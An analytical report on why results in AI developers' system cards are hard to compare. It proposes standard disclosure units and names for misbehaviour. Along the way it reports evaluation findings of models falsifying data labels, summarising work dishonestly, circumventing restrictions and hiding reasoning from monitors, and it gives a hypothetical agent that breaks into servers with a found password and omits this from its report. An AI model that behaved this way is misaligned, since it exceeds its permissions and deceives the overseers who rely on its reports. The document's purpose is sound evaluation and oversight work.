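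Reed and colleagues tried to fill one of these gaps by adding expert scores to Google's chart, but ran into the same difficulty. They note beneath the chart that the experts took a harder version of the virology test, in which they had to find every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one. The experts would presumably have done better on Gemini's version, so on this test the chart overstates Gemini's performance relative to theirs.

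### One virology test in two forms

The choice between these two versions also changed what readers learned about o3. OpenAI used the single-answer version and reported the same score for o3 as for its older model, o1. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later gave both models the multiple-response version.

| | Choose one correct answer | Find all correct answers |
|---|---|---|
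| o3 | 59% | 44% |
| o1 | 59% | 35% |
| o3's lead | 0 points | 9 points |

A reader of OpenAI's report would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of work. Reed and colleagues suggest that the single-answer form may be saturated, meaning that better models no longer get higher scores on it, although 59% would be a low score for that to happen at.

Changing the form cost o3 15 points and o1 24 points, so a single correction would not fit both. Now suppose that two companies had owned these models. One publishes o3's result on the harder form, 44%, and the other publishes o1's on the easier form, 59%. The weaker model appears to lead by 15 points. Splitting that difference in two gives:

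44 − 59 = (44 − 35) + (35 − 59) = 9 − 24 = −15

The models differ by 9 points in o3's favour, but a 24-point difference in reporting runs the other way and hides this. Readers can work this out only because SecureBio tested both models in the same way, which produced the 35% figure.

The form of the question may not account for all 24 points, because OpenAI had used an early version of the test with slightly different questions, and a different organisation ran the later test. By October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, listed a virology test with "multi-select" in the test's title. If OpenAI now uses the harder form throughout, its results will be easier to compare with SecureBio's but no longer comparable with the 59% it published for o3.

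### Prompt injection in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards

Prompt injection is useful for comparing recent cards because OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures for it and mean roughly the same thing by the term. An attacker plants an instruction somewhere a model will read it, such as an email or web page, and the test measures how often the model obeys. OpenAI calls this an indirect attack, and uses "direct attack" for a user's attempt to override instructions from the developer or from OpenAI.

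The table below covers OpenAI's results for indirect attacks and Anthropic's results for attacks on agents. The figures come from documents published between February and October 2026, and both companies have since published more cards. OpenAI reports the percentage of attacks that its models resist, so some of its figures in the table are 100 minus the reported percentage.

| Model | Attacks | Counted over | Attacks that succeed |
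|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated attacks by GPT-Red, averaged over OpenAI's test environments | Queries to the model | 3.77% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | As above | Queries to the model | 0.21% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection test, October update | Not given with the headline figure | 2.87% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | One attempt, no safeguards | Cases with a breach by that attempt | 17.8% |
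| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, no safeguards | Cases with a breach by that attempt | 78.6% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 200 attempts, with safeguards | Cases with a breach by that attempt | 57.1% |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Attempts or scenarios; the headline figure leaves this open | 2.09% |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | As above | As above | 0.41% |

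The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol also appear in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, and the figure for GPT-6 Sol also appears in Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026). The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of Anthropic's system card, and the Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 figures come from Digital Applied's summary of a later card (2026).

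Astra's rate in the last column is about half of Fable 5's, but this is not a good reason for a buyer to choose Astra, because the two rates were measured differently. OpenAI averages over several kinds of environment, while Anthropic's figure covers only coding. The attackers also differ, and a weak attacker would give any model a low rate.

The denominator could matter even more. Anthropic's 0.41% for Fable 5 could be a share of attempts, or a share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded. In the first case, if each attempt has the same independent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.9959^200). In the second case, that chance is only 0.41%.

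Readers can't use a formula to convert between the success rate for a single attempt and the rate over many attempts, because the attempts aren't independent. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. If every later attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the cumulative rate would have passed 90% by the twelfth. It was only 78.6% after 200 attempts, which suggests that some cases are much harder to attack than others. Developers who want comparable results therefore have to publish both figures, as Anthropic did for Opus 4.6.

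Some comparisons within a company are still valid. Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts with and without safeguards, and the safeguards lowered the rate from 78.6% to 57.1%. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against adaptive attacks on coding, provided that Anthropic used the same denominator for both.

Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol is also real on OpenAI's prompt injection test, but it may not carry over to other attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces the attacking model, which OpenAI trained because its latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI then used the same approach to train Astra, using an automated attacker to find weaknesses and training the model to resist it. Astra may therefore have learned to resist this kind of attacker in particular. For a related test, in which users try to talk the model into giving harmful help, OpenAI generated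 half the prompts with an attacking model that it had not used to produce training data. Separate prompt injection results for such an attacker would show how much of Astra's gain is general.

GPT-6 Sol's rate of 2.87% is nearly fourteen times Astra's. The two are from the same company and only a month apart, so a large part of the gap probably comes from the models. Readers could be sure of this only if they knew that the attacker and the environments had stayed the same between September and October. They can't safely assume similar consistency for Anthropic's models from February to June, because the earlier figures are not specifically about coding.

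An outside test offers a better chance of comparing the two companies. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that develops automated attacks, on an additional test of Astra. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. If both companies used the same version of the test, with the same attacks and number of attempts, readers could compare the results.

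### Old models and new tests

Comparing a model with the same company's previous models is easier than comparing it with a rival's, but it is still difficult when the tests change. OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them, and Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark. Both decisions make sense, since a test that every model passes is of little use, but readers lose results they could have used to compare the new card with the old one.

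A company can make results comparable again by running an earlier model on the new test. OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions to an appendix of the card. But the figures for older models in a new card can differ from those published at launch, because OpenAI may have tested later versions of them. OpenAI also corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health test, nearly three weeks after publication because of a misconfiguration. Anyone who had already copied the original scores into a comparison would have had to notice the correction to update them.

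How a company selects test cases can also favour its newest model. OpenAI built its benchmark of challenging prompts around cases that its existing models were handling badly. It also uses a fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get past a model's training to refuse. OpenAI says attackers designed these to defeat earlier models, so it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower than Astra.

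In an extreme, hypothetical example of this effect, an old model and a new one each mishandle 10% of requests, but their failures are unrelated. The developer collects 1,000 requests that the old model mishandled and gives them to both models. The old model fails nearly all of them again, and the new one fails about 100. The system card would show the failure rate falling from nearly 100% to about 10%, although the two models do equally well on ordinary requests. The developer used the same procedure for both models, so the results don't differ in how they were reported, in the usual sense. The mistake would be to treat results on requests the old model had already failed as results on requests in general.

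OpenAI warns that these error rates do not represent normal use. The warning is about the level of each rate, but it applies equally to the gap between the models. A fairer test would also include cases that the new model mishandled, or cases chosen without looking at any model's answers.

### How to count a refusal

Refusals also make system cards harder to compare, because a developer can treat them as a behaviour to measure or as an obstacle to measuring something else. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several variants of the same checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with different safeguards. One test consisted of requests for help evading screening. An early variant rarely refused when the separate biological filters were switched off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants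 with full production safeguards also refused every request.

A card that reported only the production variants would have correctly described the behaviour the public would encounter, but it would have omitted that filters provided nearly all of the protection in the early variant. Earlier OpenAI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused such requests even without filters.

Anyone running a capability test must decide how to count the questions a model declines to answer. In a fictitious example, two models take a test of 100 questions about dangerous biology.

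| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Score if refusals are failures | Score if refusals are left out | Score if refusals are successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model a | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50% | 71% | 80% |
| Model b | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% | 63% | 65% |

Model B appears more capable if refusals count as failures, and model A appears more capable under either of the other rules. Each rule has a use. A developer deciding how much protection a model needs might count refusals as successes to get an upper limit on what the model could have answered, because a refusal can conceal knowledge that a determined user would later extract. Someone who wants to know how much help an ordinary user would receive should count refusals as failures.

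Scores from two cards can't be compared directly when the cards follow different rules. If model a's developer reports 80% and model b's reports 60%, model a appears to lead by 20 points. Under a shared rule, model a might lead by 15 points or model b by 10, depending on the rule. If a developer counts refusals as successes, for example, a model that refused every question would score 100%. This rule also distorts comparisons over time, because training the next model to refuse more often will tend to raise the score even if the model answers no more questions correctly.

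Publishing the three counts would solve this, since readers could then apply whichever rule suited them. SecureBio also had access to an unreleased variant without any biological safeguards, which helps because the choice of rule hardly affects the score of a model that seldom refuses. Few outsiders can get such a variant, so readers mostly depend on the developer to state which safeguards were active and how it scored refusals, both of which STREAM asks developers to report.

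### Scope, measurement and weight

Differences in scope are clearest for dishonesty. Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports how often the model summarised its coding work dishonestly. According to Digital Applied, the rate was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) lists tests called "Blocker Deception" and "Broken Search Tool". The second checks whether a model admits that it could not search the web. A model might be honest about a missing tool and dishonest about its code, so no adjustment to the numbers would make these results comparable. One company would have to run the other's test. For the virology scores and the prompt injection rates, by contrast, the companies covered much the same thing but measured it differently.

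Differences in measurement can also make two results look more alike than they are. Anthropic's 43% for test awareness in Mythos 5.2 lies between Apollo Research's two figures for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic counted awareness that affected a choice, even if the model didn't mention it, while Apollo counted awareness that Astra voiced, even if it had no effect. Either model could score much higher than the other on a shared measure. The 43% is easier to compare with the figures cheema quotes for earlier Claude models (32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 36% for Opus 5.5), although cheema finds Anthropic's wording too confusing to be sure how common the awareness is.

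Even on the same test, a result can mean different things for two models. OpenAI reports that, in its simulation of coding work, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The same system card reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information into its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, Astra may have received fewer flags partly because its misbehaviour was harder to see. This is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, since OpenAI also found Astra better at respecting limits in other tests, but OpenAI cautions readers to bear in mind the limitations of monitoring.

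The weight given to each result matters most in the overall judgements that journalists are likely to repeat. As Campsie and colleagues note, OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model". In the card, OpenAI supports this with better results on obeying restrictions, resisting attacks and avoiding destructive actions, and treats the decline in monitorability as a separate concern. A reader who cares most about being able to catch a misbehaving model could accept every number in the card and still prefer GPT-5.6 Sol.

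## The unit of disclosure: what one comparable finding must contain

Two system cards can't be compared as wholes. Comparability depends on whether a difference comes from the models or the procedures, and every card combines many procedures. The GPT-6 Astra card has results on refusals, prompt injection, hacking and honesty, some of which come from Apollo Research or the UK's AI Security Institute rather than OpenAI. A reader can ask what the same procedure would have reported for a Claude model about any one of these results, but not about the whole card, because no single procedure produced it.

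Two cards can also be comparable on some findings and not on others. A shared Gray Swan benchmark would make OpenAI's and Anthropic's results on prompt injection comparable, but not their rates of misbehaviour in coding work. A single verdict on whether the two cards are comparable would therefore be wrong about one of these findings. A single card can also report on more than one model. Anthropic's September card covers Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's card for Astra includes figures for GPT-5.6 Sol.

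Disclosures therefore have to be compared in units smaller than a document. A unit of disclosure is the smallest finding that someone can read, count and compare on its own, with stated limits on what it covers. A number alone is too small, because nobody can interpret it without knowing how the tester produced it.

### Score, claim, test result, incident or decision

A comparable finding must contain more than the score a leaderboard lists. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two reported scores for Meta's model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge: 63.7 and 48.8. The scores differed because they were produced with different harnesses, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. Reported as scores alone, these results would be contradictory findings about one model.

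A single score can also cover too much. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a short standard form for evaluation results and includes a completed example for OLMo 2 7B, an open model. The example lists each capability test in its own row, with the metric and prompting method, but gives safety only one row and one score, 80.6. A footnote explains that the safety test combines six datasets about different aspects of safety, so two models could both score 80.6 but fail on different datasets.

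A claim is a more flexible unit. The EvalEval Coalition, a research group that runs a public website of evaluation results, treats every published evaluation as a claim, which is a useful reminder that a developer's number could be wrong. But claims vary widely in scope. "Astra is our most aligned model" and "Astra never attacked the planted flag" are both claims. The first depends on dozens of results and on how much each one matters to OpenAI. Only the second describes something another lab could test on another model.

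Decisions are even harder to compare. When a company releases a model or rates its risk as "low", its decision depends on both its findings and how much risk it is willing to accept, so two companies with identical findings could decide differently. A decision is better treated as a separate statement that cites units of disclosure, so that readers can see which findings the company relied on.

That leaves test results and incidents. A test result reported with its conditions is the best basis for a unit, because it comes from one procedure and contains enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Incidents must also be included, because they reveal behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Most have no known denominator. If a user reports that a model deleted some files, nobody may know how many similar tasks ended well. An incident can still be a unit if the developer marks the denominator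 as unknown. Readers can then compare what happened, though not how often it happens.

### What each unit has to include

STREAM's reporting criteria cover much of what a reader needs to know about a test. The list below is shorter because it includes only what a reader needs to tell two findings apart and judge whether they are comparable.

| Field | What to enter | What can go wrong without it |
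|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | What the model did, described without reference to the developer's policy | One "deception" rate covers false reports about code, another covers bluffing in a game |
| Model version | The exact version tested | Readers attribute one version's result to another with the same name |
| Conditions | Instructions, tools, reasoning effort, safeguards, number of attempts, version of the test | A change in the instructions looks like a change in the model |
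| Denominator | The kind of case counted, and how many there were | Readers compare a share of tasks with a share of completions |
| Scorer | Who or what judged each case, and by what rule | A lenient judge makes a model look better |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, or the number of independent runs | Readers take chance for a real difference |
| Source | Who ran the test, who published it and where | A developer's result passes for an independent one |
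| Identifier | A permanent label that no other unit has | Readers count one finding twice, or miss a correction |
| Rule for empty fields | What a blank means | Readers take "not tested" for "never happens" |

A finding becomes two units when any field in this list needs two entries. The AI Security Institute found that Astra went out of bounds in 12% of runs with one set of instructions and 0.4% with another, so these are two units. Individual runs are counted in the denominator, so they are not units themselves. Anthropic's automated audit would produce several dozen units for each model, one for each dimension the judge scored.

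Every Eval Ever, by Batzner and colleagues, already uses many of these fields. It is a standard file format for evaluation results and a public database that uses the format. By May 2026 the database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, with results that had arrived in 31 formats. Each record states whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and whether a higher score is better or worse. The direction matters because a score of 0.31 would be good on a test of toxic language if lower is better, but poor on many coding tests.

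Every run in the database has a randomly generated identifier. Batzner and colleagues didn't derive identifiers from the test settings, because no fixed list of settings is sure to distinguish one run from another. Both LLaMA scores can therefore stay in the database as valid records. Contributors can't alter an accepted record, so they have to file an explicit correction or retraction. A similar system for system cards would have helped anyone who copied Astra's original HealthBench scores before OpenAI corrected them.

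Empty fields need a rule because a blank can mean several things. When a setting is unknown, Every Eval Ever records it as missing rather than assuming the software's default. The EvalEval Coalition calls an absent field "a claim not made" and refuses to estimate missing scores. In disclosures about behaviour, an empty field should not be read as zero. A developer could mark it "not tested", "tested but withheld" or "not applicable". An outsider filling in the fields from the developer's card will often be able to enter only "not stated".

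A format can't supply information that nobody published. Averaged across the 31 source formats, with each weighted equally, 100% of records name the model, but only 30% give the number of samples used to estimate uncertainty, and 23% give the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's answers are.

### Evaluation Cards

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a way to read these records by combining the database with descriptions of benchmarks and information about models, and mapping different names for the same model or benchmark to one label. Most leaderboards give a model, a benchmark and a score. In an evaluation card, each score also has a path with up to five levels. The example below shows the path for GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH.

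| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together; some benchmarks have none | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own dataset and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | Part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

A path like this would also help with behaviour. Anyone entering Anthropic's 0.41% for attacks on Fable 5 would have to find out whether it was a share of attempts or of scenarios, which are different metrics.

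Each card also has four signals that tell readers how far to trust a score:

- **Reproducibility** checks whether the record includes the temperature and the maximum length of the model's output. Tests of agents also need the harness, the evaluation plan and the limits on the run. One missing field is enough to trigger a warning.
- **Completeness** is the average over 28 fields describing the benchmark and its results. A field counts as 1 if someone has filled it in and 0 if not, and fields with several parts can earn a fraction.
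- **Provenance** shows whether the developer, an independent party or both together produced the result, whether anyone else has reported it, and what risks are associated with the benchmark.
- **Comparability** compares reports of the same model on the same metric. It triggers a warning if the gap between the highest and lowest scores is more than 5% of the metric's range, whether the reports differ in their setup or in who made them.

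GPT-5's results on MATH-500 illustrate the last signal. Three organisations reported scores ranging from 84.7% (LLM Stats) to 98.9% (Artificial Analysis), a gap of 14.2 percentage points, which is well over the threshold.

Reuel and colleagues then applied the signals to about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one field needed for reproducibility. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers filled in none of the basic reproducibility fields, while outsiders filled in an average of 16.6%. Median completeness was 10.7%, or three fields out of 28.

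For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results, so readers usually have no second result to check against the first. Where several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model, their scores diverged by more than the threshold in 94 of 181 groups, or 51.9%. Reuel and colleagues also give a divergence rate of 7.2% for all pairs with more than one reporting party, but for many of those pairs the parties may not have reported a common metric, so no divergence could have been found. The word "party" is also ambiguous. The formula for divergence distinguishes parties by their relation to the developer, so two independent organisations would count as one, but an example in the paper compares two such organisations.

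That example also shows why the model version matters. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

The audit's main limitation for behavioural transparency is that most of its corpus appears to consist of capability benchmarks. Reuel and colleagues sort benchmarks into 18 categories, such as mathematics, law and software engineering. Only safety, hallucination and perhaps robustness are mainly about behaviour. The labels are approximate because a language model assigned them from the benchmarks' names alone. For example, it put JudgeBench, which tests how well models grade other models' work, under law until a reviewer corrected it. The 96.5% figure is therefore good evidence of how people report capability tests, but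 the figure for behavioural tests could be higher or lower. The database also omits any system card result that nobody has added.

Some of the signals would need changes before they suited behaviour. A threshold of 5% of the scale is too coarse for rare misbehaviour. If one lab reported that a model deceived users in 0.1% of tasks and another reported 4% for the same model, the difference would not trigger a warning, although the second rate is forty times the first. The threshold also ignores sampling error, so small tests could trigger warnings by chance. The basic reproducibility fields leave out the safeguards and the wording of the instructions, which can affect behaviour far more than the maximum answer length.

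### The same errors, different denominators

Two records may use the same name for a metric but different denominators. Batzner and colleagues give the example of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. The calculation divides the model's total prediction error by the length of the text and raises *e* to the result. One widely used script measures length in tokens, the fragments a model splits text into, while another setup measures it in words.

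| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

The total error in each row is the same. Switching from tokens to words adds 1.4 to one model's perplexity and 3.3 to the other's, so readers can't convert between the columns by adding a fixed amount.

The choice of denominator can also reverse the ranking of two models. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of factual questions. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) argue that many tests encourage models to guess because they score a wrong answer no lower than an admission of ignorance. Their main score therefore penalises wrong answers and gives refusals zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* also lists a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions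 the model didn't answer correctly, including those it answered partially or declined.

In the following fictitious example, two models answer the same 100 questions and give no partial answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 20 |
| Wrong | 20 | 32 |
| Declined | 20 | 48 |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 50% | 40% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 20% | 32% |
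| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 25% | 62% |

Model A has the higher hallucination rate, although it gives fewer wrong answers. The rate is meant to show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, and by that measure model B is more cautious. Someone who wants to know how often a model will mislead them needs the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, and model A does better on that figure. If they already have an answer and want to know how likely it is to be wrong, they need wrong answers as a share of questions attempted.

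Even as a measure of caution, the hallucination rate is weaker because its denominator contains different questions for each model, although the test, conditions and scorer are the same. Model A is judged on 40 questions and model B on 80, and model A's 40 may be unusually hard or include more questions with a tempting wrong answer. A fairer comparison would use only the questions that neither model answered correctly, which requires results for each question, not just totals. Every Eval Ever has an optional file for such results.

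The problem affects real models too. Artificial Analysis reports that Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum effort setting, has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model must have been wrong on about 12% of all questions, or about 57% of the 21% it didn't answer correctly. A headline could truthfully report either error rate, but the two would give readers very different impressions.

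Journalists have misstated the definition. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It then gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Both figures can't be right under that definition, because the right and wrong answers would add up to 142%. Under the actual definition, the model was wrong on about 40% of questions. The Decoder, a news site, correctly explained that a high rate indicates overconfidence rather than ignorance, but it described the denominator as "all incorrect attempts", which would make every model's rate 100%. Both mistakes would be less likely if the unit of disclosure included the denominator next to the percentage.

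A comparable finding must also include the version of the test. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' net scores fell even though the models had not changed.

### A system card passage as units

Apollo Research's results on falsified data labels and awareness of being tested, in the GPT-6 Astra card, illustrate how a disclosure would be converted into units. The passage contains four findings and one judgement, that rare misbehaviour isn't substantial evidence either way. The identifiers in the table are invented.

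| Field | AR-1 | AR-2 | AR-3 | AR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Falsifies data labels | Falsifies data labels | Voices awareness of being tested | Voices awareness of being tested |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra |
| Conditions | Simulated research task | Simulated research task | High reasoning effort | Maximum reasoning effort |
| Result | 0.17% | 36% | 41.1% | 50.6% |
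| Denominator | 10,000 runs | 100 runs | Samples (number to be added) | Samples (number to be added) |
| Uncertainty (95%) | 0.11% to 0.27% | 27% to 46% | Needs the number of samples | Needs the number of samples |
| Source | Apollo ran the test, OpenAI published it | Same | Same | Same |

If the runs were independent, the intervals follow from the counts by Wilson's formula. They are too far apart for chance to explain the difference between the models, even though Sol had only a hundredth as many runs. To tell whether the difference comes from the models, a reader also needs fields such as the scorer, the exact model versions and the reasoning effort in the labelling task. Someone converting the card would have to search the rest of it for these and enter "not stated" only for any they couldn't find.

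The table also makes it easier to see that the samples in AR-3 and AR-4 may not have come from the 10,000 labelling runs. A reader of the original passage might assume that they did, and conclude that Astra knew it was being tested in about half of those runs. Each unit needs to include any such link between samples and runs, because readers can no longer guess it from the order of the sentences.

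Apollo's judgement doesn't fit in the table, because it is about what the findings mean. It should accompany AR-1 as a stated limit. Otherwise someone could copy the 0.17% into a chart without the testers' reservations about it.

### One incident or five?

Developers can also count incidents in different ways. Suppose a coding agent finds a password in a log file, uses it to enter five servers in one afternoon and then leaves this out of its report. Its developer could count one incident because it all happened in one session, two because the agent both broke in and concealed it, or five because it entered five servers. A developer that counted servers would look much worse than a rival that counted sessions.

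Software security has rules for a similar problem. The CVE Program (the letters stand for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) maintains a public list of software vulnerabilities, each with an identifier such as CVE-2017-0143. Authorised organisations, many of them software suppliers, assign the identifiers. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, tell them how to count:

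- Vulnerabilities that can be fixed independently should get separate identifiers.
- If one flaw occurs only when another does, they count as one.
- If it isn't clear whether two flaws can be fixed independently, they should share an identifier.
- Products that are vulnerable because they share the same code must share an identifier.
- If it isn't clear whether the products share the vulnerable code, they should get separate identifiers.

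Organisations can merge or split identifiers as they learn more. When a published identifier becomes redundant, they have to reject it and explain why. The rules also let them list a product's status as "unknown", but they should resolve that status within a reasonable time.

The CVE Program used to decide how many identifiers to assign based on the type of vulnerability. Its *CVE Counting* (2016), a draft for comment, proposed basing the count on which vulnerabilities can be fixed independently. One advantage of this method is that revising the list of types doesn't change the total.

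Under these rules, what the agent did that afternoon would probably count as two flaws. A fix that stopped it from using stray passwords would protect all five servers, but the misleading report might need a separate fix. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share a model, so a flaw in that model would have one identifier for both products.

But independent fixability is harder to judge for a model than for ordinary software. An engineer can often point to the lines of code that cause a vulnerability. A developer that wants a model to stop using stray passwords may have to retrain it and see what else changes. Retraining might make the model's reports more honest, or teach it to conceal break-ins better. Fixability also depends on the remedy, since changing the password would protect the servers without altering the model's tendency. The CVE rules therefore apply more easily to faults in safeguards and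 tools than to the tendencies of models.

Counting events and causes separately would be safer. A rate's denominator determines how many events to count. If an agent misbehaves in five logins during one session, the developer records one event when counting sessions and five when counting logins. A separate identifier could link events that seem to share a cause, and the developer could merge or split these identifiers without changing any published rate.

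*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes identifiers of this second kind. Each AI Safety Hazard (ASH) identifier includes the year and a number, as in ASH-2025-0023. In the paper's fictitious example, users of a health chatbot get dangerous medical advice by framing their questions around celebrity wellness trends. The safety team treats this as a new variant of a known hazard and gives it a new identifier, ASH-2025-0142. Engineers update a filter and the chatbot's instructions, and the next version of the system card lists the hazard and the changes. Someone could reasonably argue that the variant should have kept the old identifier. The CVE rules allow either choice when an earlier fix turns out to be incomplete, so two developers could follow them and still publish different totals.

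ASH identifiers would also come from the companies that build the systems, since no central body exists to assign them. Sidhpurwala and colleagues acknowledge that this could lead to confusion and overlapping identifiers, but consider it better than nothing. Software security has a similar conflict of interest. PortSwigger's *If the organization is a CNA, they seem to get control* reports security researchers' concerns about letting suppliers assign identifiers for flaws in their own products. The CVE Program gives the supplier the first opportunity to assign an identifier. If the supplier declines to do so for a publicly known vulnerability, or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising organisation has to decide whether the vulnerability exists and, if so, have someone else assign one. AI developers would face no such check without a central body.

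### Transcripts and overall judgements

One objection to units is that some findings lose their meaning when split up. A transcript may show a model becoming gradually more deceptive over fifty messages, none of which looks alarming alone. A judgement may depend on several weak pieces of evidence that matter only in combination.

Transcripts should be kept whole. A unit describes one finding, which can be about an entire conversation, and it can link to the full record. Every Eval Ever's optional file can hold complete conversations, including an agent's use of tools. Where privacy or security prevents publication, the developer can note in the unit that it has withheld the transcript. The unit's fields help readers find the transcript and see how typical it is, which is hard to judge from a striking example in a long document.

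Long documents can lack context too. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 0 to 2 on how fully they described nine aspects of the work. The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated, but only 0.35 for the access and resources the testers had, and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid. A required field for each of these would have made the omissions obvious.

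Overall judgements are harder to report in these units. A company can list the units that support its judgement, but the list won't show how the company weighed them or what its staff knew from experience and never recorded. Anthropic should therefore continue to explain in prose why it rates misalignment risk as "low", and give identifiers for the evidence it relies on. Readers could then use the evidence even if they disagreed with the reasoning.

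Readers also cannot tell from the published units what a developer has left out altogether. Every published unit in Anthropic's alignment assessment could have been accurate and complete without exposing the two observations that the draft covered only in aggregate. Anthropic could have given each observation its own identifier and marked the details as withheld until the third party involved agreed to their release, so that outsiders would at least have known how many findings they were missing.

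## A shared taxonomy: putting the same behaviour under the same name

A schema can require developers to fill in the behaviour field in a unit of disclosure, but it can't make them use the same names. One lab might enter "credential misuse" and another "overeager tool use" for the same act, and a reader who searched for one name would miss the other. A taxonomy supplies the names and the rules for deciding which findings belong under each. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, defines a taxonomy as a "systematic classification of items into generic groups".

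A shared name doesn't help if it covers different things. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI lists "circumventing restrictions" among the bad outcomes in its workplace tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol produced that outcome in 0.4% of cases. A separate test begins just after the model has met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. In that test, Sol tried to get round the barrier in 64% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. Anyone who put both results under the same heading could make Sol look either very obedient or very disobedient. Differences between the tests explain some of the gap. But the 64% also includes attempts that broke only the spirit of a restriction, and a shared category would need a rule on whether those count.

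### Words that imply intent

Many of the usual names for misbehaviour describe a motive as well as an act, but a tester can observe only the act and has to infer the motive. "Deception" suggests that the model meant to mislead, "scheming" that it pursues a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate, and "sycophancy" that it agrees with people to please them.

Definitions of deception differ. OpenAI's coding deception test counts misleading statements in the model's final response, such as false reports that it finished an action or verified its work. In its tests of Astra, Apollo Research looked for cases where a model strategically misrepresents, omits or conceals information that users or developers would consider important. Anthropic uses more than one term. Its September card reports separately on whether the model falsely claims to have completed tasks. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a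 set of notes on the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists a monitoring category called "clearly dishonest behaviors", with a rate below 0.0002% of completions.

Suppose an agent misreads a log and tells the user that every test passed, when half failed. OpenAI's definition would probably include this, because the statement is misleading whatever the reason for it. Apollo's would exclude it, because an honest mistake isn't strategic. Anthropic might record it as a false claim but not as clear dishonesty. Suppose instead that the agent deletes a file, reasons that the user would object, and leaves the deletion out of an otherwise accurate report. Apollo's definition plainly covers this. OpenAI's examples are all false statements, so the result under its definition would depend on whether the scorer considered an omission misleading.

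Another weakness of categories that require evidence of intent is that a model's behaviour may no longer meet their criteria if the model reveals less in its chain of thought, which is already a concern with Astra. Level 4, the top of OpenAI's severity scale, is one such category because it requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan. Outside synthetic tests, level 4 has appeared only as a false positive. Such plans may not exist, or the monitor may be unable to recognise them.

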